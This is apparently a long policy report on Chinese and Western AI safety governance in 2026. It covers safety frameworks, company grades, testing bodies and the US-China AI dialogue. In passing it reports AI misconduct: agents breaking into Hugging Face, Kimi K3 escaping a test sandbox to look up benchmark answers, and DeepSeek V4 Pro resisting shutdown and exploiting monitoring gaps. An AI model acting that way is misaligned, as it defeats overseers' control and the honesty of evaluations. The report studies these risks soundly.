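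The same plan has thirteen indicators. Eleven are "expected" results, including the adoption rate, the number of AI companies and a fivefold increase in computing power. Only two are binding, and both come under the heading "safe and controllable". Unlawful information may make up at most 5 percent of training data, and at least 90 percent of what models generate must pass inspection. So on paper, Chongqing's officials are required to meet the safety targets but not the growth targets. However, the binding targets mostly continue content controls that China began before 2025, and they would not stop a model from helping someone attack a computer network.

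### Reported progress

Chinese officials have published several impressive figures, but they measure different things.

| Measure | What it covers | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Plus target | Smart devices, agents and other applications | Above 70% by 2027, above 90% by 2030 |
| Penetration in key industries | Use of AI in industries the government considers important | Above 80% in late 2026 |
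| Adoption of generative AI | People who use tools such as chatbots | 42.8% at the end of 2025, above 50% by mid-2026 |

Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) attributes the industry figure to the planning commission. The figure does not show that China has already met the 2027 target, because a factory might count after installing one AI camera to check for faulty parts. The figures on generative AI are clearer. Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) reported 602 million users at the end of 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. The adoption rate of 42.8 percent must be a share of the whole population. By June 2026 there were over 700 million users.

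People's Daily's *人工智能赋能千行百业* (2026), a progress report from early December, put the core AI industry's output in the first half of the year at more than 750 billion yuan. It counted over 1,000 applications in 20 industries, including steel, cars and medicines. It gave no figure for the adoption rate in the national target.

Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning commission, said in November that China had more than 10,000 advanced smart factories, where AI inspects products and diagnoses faults. But Yang Chao, a researcher at a State Council think tank, thought factories struggled to adopt AI on a large scale, and he blamed cost, varied production conditions, and strict requirements for data and reliability more than weaknesses in the models (China Daily, *Use of AI to expand across industries*, 2026). The economist Zhu Keli told Xinhua that schools, hospitals and government offices should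 not rush to adopt AI.

### The opinions of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 the party's Central Committee and the State Council issued *关于发展新质生产力的意见* (2026), their opinions on developing "new quality productive forces", the party's name for growth based on advanced technology. The tenth of the document's nineteen measures is to implement AI Plus fully.

Three of the four sentences under that heading are about growth. They call for AI in older industries, cars, phones and humanoid robots, for more computing power and data, and for more places to test applications. Liu Zhenzhong, a researcher at the planning commission, said these test sites would greatly reduce what companies spend on trial and error, according to 华尔街见闻's *中共中央、国务院：部署19项重点举措，全面实施“人工智能+”行动*. The fourth requires officials to build systems for "technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response" and to keep AI safe, reliable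 and controllable.

This sentence repeats the 2025 safety item almost word for word. But the order now comes from the party leadership as well as the cabinet, and it appears in the same passage as the order to spread AI, so a ministry cannot easily treat the monitoring system as another agency's responsibility. The leaders did not say which agency should build the system, by when, or which risks it should monitor. The fifteenth measure, on market regulation, adds a short instruction to strengthen the governance of AI and biology, also without details.

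### The argument from development priority

The argument against the reversal claim is that governments show their priorities through targets, money and the choice of who is in charge. AI Plus sets percentage targets and deadlines for adoption and has a powerful agency coordinating it, while safety is one item out of fourteen and has no numerical target. A city like Chongqing can impress Beijing by reaching 70 percent adoption a year early, but has no comparable target for testing dangerous models. Even the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 calls innovation the "first task". On this view, Xi's warnings about loss of control did not change what the government asks its officials to do.

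This is a good argument against the idea that China chose caution over growth, but it is less convincing as proof that China does not take severe risks seriously, for two reasons.

**Spreading the use of AI differs from racing to build more capable models.** AI Plus mostly pays for ordinary uses of AI. The planning commission gives priority to dirty and dangerous jobs such as mining, work at height and disaster rescue. People's Daily described a lithium mine in the Kunlun Mountains with more than 50 driverless trucks, and a fishmonger in Shenzhen who used an AI tool to design a salmon platter. Neither use brings anyone closer to a system that could escape human control. In theory, a country could reach 90 percent adoption with the models it already has, while a developer elsewhere trained a far more dangerous model that hardly anybody used.

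In practice, Chinese officials do not separate adopting AI from advancing it. The State Council's opinions also support new model designs, better chips and very large computing clusters. Wang said that China would use practical applications to drive technical innovation, so adoption is partly a way to improve the technology. At a new computing centre in Wuxi, built with Chinese hardware, training accounts for more than 62 percent of the business. The centre has only 2,000 chips in its first phase, but Chongqing wants clusters of 10,000. Chongqing also funds research on general-purpose AI that can learn and evolve by itself, which is close to the self-improvement that Framework 3.0 warns about.

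Fast adoption can also make a failure worse. If communications networks largely run themselves by 2028, as the industry ministry hopes, an agent that misbehaves inside one could do more damage than today. So the distinction weakens the argument but does not refute it, because AI Plus, though mainly a programme for using AI, also helps to build stronger AI and increases dependence on it.

**A government can promote AI and regulate it at the same time.** China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) reports that the number of generative AI users rose by 98 million in the first half of 2026. It also cites Wang Changqing of the China Internet Network Information Center, a state body that collects internet statistics, who said the authorities had written about 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that the planning commission's aims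 for the next five years include better governance rules and a response to AI's effects on society.

China's government promoted AI companions but still imposed a binding ban on some of them for minors. In August 2025 the State Council called for faster development of companionship apps and praised AI's ability to comfort people. Eight months later, five agencies banned virtual partners for minors, although they softened other parts of the same rules.

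The second reply is right that ranking development first does not rule out strict rules on severe risks. But nearly all the rules Chinese officials have written deal with children, ethics, labels and unlawful content. The monitoring and emergency systems ordered in October could be the start of broader regulation. They would be evidence of it if officials assigned a named agency to watch for models that deceive their testers or help with weapons, and required developers to report what they find.

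### Growth plans in the West

Western governments also put growth first and add safety measures to it. The US AI Action Plan paired deregulation with tests of frontier models, Britain presented its renamed AI Security Institute as a way to "unleash growth", and the EU kept its rules for the most capable models but delayed other AI rules.

Britain and the EU also put growth first, and the evidence suggests that they care about frontier safety, so China's focus on growth does not prove that it doesn't. AI Plus compares badly on a narrower point, because the Chinese leadership ordered a warning system without naming hacking or biological weapons as dangers. American officials named both among the dangers they wanted to test for, and the EU can fine a developer that fails to assess them.

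## What AI developers and testing bodies do in practice

The leading American companies still test their models for severe risks more thoroughly than Chinese companies do, and they publish more of the results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which assessed nine developers in July, gave its three highest grades to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. None of the three Chinese companies in the index had published a plan for handling severe risks. The gap began to narrow that autumn, when several Chinese developers released outside test results or limited what their models learned about hacking. By then, the leading American companies had weakened some of their promises.

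### Safety frameworks and the Seoul promises

A frontier safety framework is a company's written plan for severe risks. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates models, describes the usual contents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The company tests a model during training, before release and afterwards, using methods meant to bring out its full capabilities. If the tests reveal a danger that its safeguards can't manage, the company should halt development or release.

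Companies that joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul promised to publish such plans. According to a November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), at least 12 companies had one by then, more than double the number at the start of the year. Mistral, which had missed the original deadline, still had none in June 2026.

The Chinese signatories did worse as a group. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that by October 2025 none of the three, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI, had kept the promises they signed. It also calls compliance worldwide "patchy".

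In December 2024, seventeen Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, made a separate domestic pledge through an industry alliance close to the government. They promised to test their models for weaknesses, set up safety teams and be more open about what their models can do. DeepSeek did not join a second round of pledges in 2025. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post reported, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had tested its models for frontier risks such as self-replication. The company did not publish the results, so outsiders could not judge how good the tests were.

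The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote China's most detailed framework with Concordia AI and released it in July 2025. For each risk, the framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line to mark an unacceptable danger. A developer can release a model below both lines and keep monitoring it. Above the yellow line, the model needs stronger safeguards and a restricted release. Above the red line, the developer should suspend work on the model or keep it from users.

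In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory applied these lines to recent models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and a few reasoning models crossed it for self-replication or deception. No model reached the yellow line for hacking, but the tests predate the rapid gains in hacking ability in 2026.

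The laboratory cannot make other developers follow its framework. Western companies write their own frameworks, so they can change them. By June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came near a danger threshold. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

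The companies have an argument for the change, because a developer that stops alone loses business while its rivals build the same dangerous model. But a promise that depends on what rivals do protects the public only as well as the least careful competitor allows. The reviewers also found that the frameworks rarely contain numerical thresholds, that OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisers, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against its executives' wishes. Most Western signatories kept the Seoul promise to publish a plan, but several of the plans now commit them to less than before.

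### The AI Safety Index

Seven outside experts graded the companies for the index on 37 indicators in six areas. The panel included Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, the dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing. The table shows each company's overall result, its grade for risk assessment (which covers tests for dangerous abilities), and whether it had published a framework. The highest possible score is 4.3.

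| Company | Home country | Overall grade and score | Risk assessment | Published framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ (2.66) | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | C (2.01) | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | United States | D+ (1.32) | D+ | Yes |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | D- (0.88) | F | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | No |
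| xAI | United States | F (0.65) | D- | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | No |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | No |

Nationality explains only part of the result, since Zhipu and Alibaba scored higher than Elon Musk's xAI and Europe's leading developer. No company did better than D+ on "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. But the scores count against the idea that Chinese companies had already become more careful than Western ones. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Zhipu's and DeepSeek's grades fell and Alibaba's stayed the same. The reviewers also attributed the Chinese companies' marks largely to China's regulations. One called it "complete passivity" for a developer of highly advanced AI to leave the whole subject to the government.

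The index measures openness as well as safety. The reviewers relied mostly on public documents, so a company that tests its models in secret may get the same mark as one that does not test them. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company to do so. The institute also campaigns on the subject it grades. Companies earn credit on one indicator for answering its survey, and on another for endorsing a 2025 statement it organised against building superintelligence. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before that summer's incidents and the Chinese disclosures that autumn.

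Concordia AI avoids some of these problems by testing models itself. Its risk index weighs what a model can do against how well its safeguards hold. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which covers an early edition, reports that the highest index rose over one year by 50 percent for loss of control, 38 percent for biology, 31 percent for cyberattacks and 17 percent for chemistry. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk in all four areas. The index for DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models rose sharply at first and later declined for cyberattacks.

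An American organisation that reviews documents and a Chinese one that runs tests both found stronger safety work at Anthropic and OpenAI. Concordia's later results for the industry as a whole were less reassuring. In May 2026 its newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but protection against loss of control had stagnated. By August Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed an important threshold.

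### New disclosures by Chinese developers

Until recently, Chinese developers rarely published safety reports. In her column on the country's AI industry, Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 3.6 percent, about 31, came with a safety report from the developer.

In November 2026 Tencent, the company behind the WeChat app, published an 81-page system card for its new model, Hy4. A system card is a developer's account of how it tested a model and what risks it found. Tencent's included independent evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese company. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that Tencent also limited the cybersecurity material in the model's training data to make it less useful for cyberattacks and harmful biological research. Tencent published the card after the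 launch. When it announced Hy4 on 4 November, it promised the card and the model's weights "in the coming days" (Tencent, 2026).

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI for an outside test of its V4 Pro model that same month. Concordia designed and ran the tests, the two sides agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings, according to Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The tests covered areas including cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Crónica Viva's *DeepSeek pagó una evaluación externa* (2026), which draws on the South China Morning Post, reports that the testers found the model had a "limited capacity" to copy itself or deceive its makers but sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was much safer than the version from April.

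In October, a Chinese safety group had reported similar results for DeepSeek's latest model. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) adds that the model could exploit gaps in monitoring and would follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

Concordia's report is a real advance on unpublished tests, but it has two weaknesses. First, the tested version dates from August and the report from late November, so the published findings could not have informed the decision to release that version. Second, the developer paid the tester. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had the same concern about outside testers paid by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A fixed fee and no veto for the developer reduce the problem, but a consultancy may still hope for more work from a client.

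Moonshot, a start-up in Beijing, took a more technical approach with its Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and then measured the effect with its own test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
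| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3, so the released version is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. A model can probably learn much about attacking software from ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. One company can also achieve only a limited amount alone, because an attacker could download DeepSeek's model, which scored higher.

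Other companies took smaller steps. Zhipu carried out security reviews of its GLM-5.3 model and released the weights in stages, ByteDance set up a safety department, and Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship model.

### What the incidents of 2026 revealed

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the highest grades, had the best-known failures of the year. During internal tests, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models attacked outside organisations. Both companies had detailed frameworks and large safety teams but failed to contain these tests.

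OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing only after "some period of broad internal use" by employees. The index's reviewers found that almost no company lets truly independent experts check its safety evaluations. None of the companies had run trials on its flagship model to measure how much it helps people cause harm.

In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got round the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute and looked up a benchmark's answers online. The Straits Times took this as a sign that Chinese models, like American ones, could evade controls on what they can access and do.

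OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents. Chinese developers have no clear legal duty to do the same, and few of them publish safety reports, so their lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that they have had fewer. A simple count of reported incidents would make companies that disclose more look worse.

### Government testing bodies

The main public testing bodies differ greatly in size and access. Their staffing and funding figures come from different years, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

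| Body | Staff and money | Access to models | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | £100 million in initial funding (2023); more than 100 technical staff (2025) | By agreement with developers | Public reports on hacking, biology, chemistry and autonomy |
| America's CAISI | Up to $10 million from Congress for its predecessor (2024) | By voluntary agreement | Evaluations of foreign models, among others |
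| EU AI Office | 36 people in the model evaluation unit (2026) | Can demand it by law | Requests for information; no formal case by early December 2026 |
| Members of China's AI safety association | No joint secretariat at its launch (2025) | Mostly depends on developers' consent | Benchmarks and risk reports, many without model names |

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AISI found that models in 2025 began to complete hacking tasks that normally require more than ten years of experience, whereas in 2023 they could manage only beginners' tasks. Their success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5 percent to over 40 percent. Models also outperformed experts with doctorates at solving laboratory problems. Governments can use such figures to track the growth of dangerous abilities without relying on companies' claims.

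The closest Chinese equivalent is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. It found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. In February 2026, CAICT extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks, a change that *AI Safety in China #26* calls the benchmark's most comprehensive overhaul since it began in 2024.

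CAICT invites companies to register for its tests, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. It has found high risks in some models but does not name most of them, so customers cannot tell which products to avoid, though companies can learn about their own weaknesses. Graylin and colleagues say Chinese testers are also short of computing power.

### Open-weight models

Most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The top American companies mostly keep their models' parameters private. It is hard to say which practice is safer.

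Outsiders can inspect an open-weight model without the developer's permission. British and American officials jointly evaluated Kimi K3, and a Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five open-weight models for early signs of abilities that could lead to loss of control. Open models also help defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, it used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 because the more restricted American models were less useful.

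The main objection, raised in China's Framework 3.0, is that anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, and its developer cannot fix or recall every copy. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) notes that people can bypass V4 Pro's safeguards too, so its better test results may not apply to a modified copy.

Testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. The companies that release the most capable open models have usually published less about such tests than their American rivals with closed models. Removing dangerous training data, as Moonshot and Tencent did, suits open models better than an outside filter, which users can delete. A skilled user with suitable data could still teach the model some of what the developer left out.

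*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, proposes a compromise in which developers open a model in stages, and only with credible evidence that they can manage its risks. Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 resembles this, although the final stage is as irreversible as any other open release. Alibaba has kept its most powerful model closed. This decision reduces the risk of misuse but also lets the company charge for access, so it is not clear proof of caution.

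Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* infers that Chinese officials have so far accepted the risk of open models, since they let developers release DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Open models bring China influence because people around the world build products on them. Officials may become less willing to accept the risk as the models improve. According to Lawfare, the joint British and American evaluation put Kimi K3 about six months behind the best American models. If that gap holds, a hacking ability that first appears in a closed American model could be free to download about six months later. Lawfare's contributors expect neither government to be happy when everyone has such a tool.

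## The slowdown debate and the Trump-Xi talks of late 2026

In autumn 2026 the heads of leading American AI companies called for slower development of frontier AI. Slowing down would have required sacrifices from both the United States and China, so their responses are a better test of the reversal claim than speeches or voluntary guidance. Neither government agreed to slow down. But at two summits, in Washington and Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to the American side, they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

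### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face breach, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

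By "pacing" Amodei did not mean that companies should stop training models. They would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

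1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models. Some bank regulators already place supervisors inside banks in this way.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. They would need help from governments, because some agreements of this kind are legally difficult.
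3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators. Global coordination would depend mainly on China, and Amodei attached conditions to it. He wanted Washington to slow China's progress by keeping US restrictions on advanced chips, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report. He also thought democracies should slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead.

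In *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, Gibson (2026) reported that other AI company leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, had joined the call within two days. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could benefit the leading company, although Amodei's plan would also open that company to outside inspectors.

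### The replies from Beijing and Washington

On 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that AI matters to the wellbeing of all humanity, that every country should help to develop it openly, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The state-run newspaper Global Times was harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China.

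Chen (2026), a reporter for the newspaper, gave the Chinese reasoning at more length in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. Xin Qiang, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University, said Americans feared that China would catch up if the United States slowed down, and that this fear was pushing safety aside. He argued that countries should not use AI governance to lock in a technological lead. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, said China was already developing AI and its rules in parallel.

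None of them denied the dangers. Chen's article listed recent incidents and warnings at Anthropic and OpenAI as evidence that advanced systems were going beyond what their developers intended. The Chinese complaint was about the terms, and it was fair, since Amodei was asking China to cooperate on safety while the United States kept it short of chips. But Guo did not offer to slow down on equal terms either.

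Trump rejected the idea for a different reason. On 13 September he compared critics of AI to "very negative forces" who described scenarios that would not happen. He said the United States was leading China, that whoever wins the AI race "wins", and that he would put guardrails in place. House Speaker Mike Johnson also saw a need for guardrails, but said Congress would not lead the way on regulating AI safety. He thought losing the lead to China would threaten national security.

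Each government named the other as a reason for refusing a slowdown. The American objection applies less well to Amodei's plan than the Chinese one does, because he designed the plan to preserve the American lead. Trump was therefore turning down even a slowdown on terms that favoured the United States.

Some people with ties to the Chinese government were more open to talks. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that it would be enough for Trump and Xi to acknowledge that AI posed risks to both countries.

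### The Washington summit

Trump and Xi had already discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Officials took up the subject again in New York on 20 September, during trade talks between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng (China Daily, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called the new talks the two countries' first AI dialogue, though Biden's officials had met a Chinese delegation in Geneva in 2024.

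Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last evening, the White House issued a fact sheet on its results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they are almost identical apart from the name of the technology and one preposition.

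| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American text probably covers the same systems as the Chinese one. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese government did not use it in its text. The difference could still cause trouble if an official later argued that an ordinary AI agent's failure was not covered because the agent was not superintelligent.

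The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged the two governments to discuss pacing, define urgent safety concerns and share research. The agreed wording on risks and benefits allows for all of this but commits neither government to it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

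Each government then described the dialogue to suit its wider policy. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In China, a commentary on the news site China Economic Net called it a new regular platform that could help build global rules, and criticised barriers to trade and technology.

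Four days after the visit ended, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord did encourage steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators, so Trump accepted part of the proposal's first step but rejected the proposal's goal of slowing down.

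### What the incident channel lacks

Some people compared the new channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents were serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but the fact sheet contains no such definition.

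If an AI agent escaped from a test at a Chinese company and broke into an American electricity supplier, American officials might mistake this for a deliberate attack by the Chinese state. A quick message from Beijing could stop them from retaliating. Bessent has similarly described the purpose of the dialogue as preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems".

Chinese officials would have to know about the escape to send the message in time, but neither country has a national law that clearly requires developers to report one. Officials would then have to decide that the incident qualified and accept the risk that the other government would use the admission against them. A channel without agreed thresholds or domestic reporting rules may still be useful in a crisis that both sides can already see, but it is much less likely to give early warning.

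### The Shenzhen meeting

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent raised expectations for the next meeting. He said the talks in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would have been substantive work on frontier safety.

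Six days later the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Of the steps either government took around the two summits, this was the most likely to slow frontier development, though the slowdown would be in China. The United States loses some chip sales, but perhaps not many, because Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the chips they could still buy under licence.

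Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, amid the friction over chips that Ng described. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Trump told the wider summit the United States opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, though he acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the official Chinese account, in which Xi asked for coordination against the security risks of AI and said the technology must always remain under human control. Trump mentioned "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation, alongside farm products and energy.

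The accounts of what they agreed differ:

- **"Minimum guardrails".** BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to establish these for AI safety. The official Chinese account does not mention them, and Bessent did not use the phrase when he described the results the next day. The claim therefore needs better confirmation.
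- **Humans in military decisions.** Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed on this, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He first spoke of "any military decisions" and later of no "major military operation" without a human. The narrower version would allow autonomous weapons in smaller actions.

If Bessent is right, the military understanding goes well beyond the Lima agreement of 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But both governments included the Lima agreement in their official summaries, while the Chinese account of Shenzhen contains only Xi's general remark about human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) observed that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

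It is also unclear whether the dialogue's November round took place. The leaders talked about AI in Shenzhen, and officials could count that as the promised exchange. But neither the Chinese account nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mention a separate session or any exchange of testing methods. The leaders had only an hour, in which they also had to cover trade, Taiwan and drug trafficking, so they had no time for such technical work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

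### Where the pressure for restraint came from

The best-known appeals for restraint came from people who build frontier AI, most of them in the United States. In July 2026, two months before Amodei's essay, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The figure comes from IFP, an American think tank, which wants Washington to use its dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid capability gains and prepare ways to verify that both sides follow them. Without verification, neither government is likely to hold back its developers, because it cannot tell whether the other is doing the same.

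But the companies' support for restraint has hardly been tested. Several had already weakened their promises to pause unilaterally, and a coordinated slowdown would hurt each of them less than pausing alone.

In November, Amodei (2026) made more specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also pace frontier development and set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He welcomed the incident channel with China but still supported export controls, and he called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but he noted that OpenAI wanted to pace too.

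The prominence of Americans in the slowdown debate counts against the idea that concern about frontier AI moved from the West to China. In autumn 2026 the most detailed proposals for restraint still came from American developers and researchers, and the governments most willing to support binding tests were those behind the Finland-Norway call. Xi spoke about human control more readily than Trump did, but he did not offer to slow China's developers. Chinese scientists have signed appeals for caution in the past, and the party limits what they can publish, so Chinese researchers may be as worried as American ones.

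## Explanations for the change on each side

Chinese leaders talked more about the dangers of AI after 2024. Western leaders talked less about them in 2025, then more again in 2026. Several explanations for each change could be true at once, but they predict different behaviour, so they can be tested against what governments have done and what they do next.

### Scientists and unofficial dialogues

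Chinese officials may simply have come to believe their own scientists. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) makes the best case for this. It traces the idea through a small group of well-connected experts, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who talked to foreign researchers and then argued for precautions at home.

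Such people have more influence in Beijing than they would in Washington. Sheehan explains that technology executives often dominate American debates on AI policy, while in China academics fill the government's advisory bodies. Andrew Yao, whose scientific work Xi has praised in a public letter, told the Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy, chaired the committee behind the 2021 ethical norms that Xi later echoed. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), Yi Zeng, who sits on a national committee on AI governance, told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction.

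Many of these experts also met foreign colleagues in unofficial dialogues, where people can speak without committing their governments. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Tsinghua professor Zhang Ya-Qin started in October 2023. Scientists from China and the West meet for a few days and sign a joint statement. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings so far, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. In London the scientists predicted that within a year, groups with little technical skill would gain some hacking abilities that only states have now. They added that a serious AI disaster could destroy public trust in the technology, as Chernobyl did for nuclear power. That argument might persuade even an official who cares mainly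 about growth. In another series, Chinese and European experts met four times in 2024 and 2025 to discuss AI and international security, according to Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

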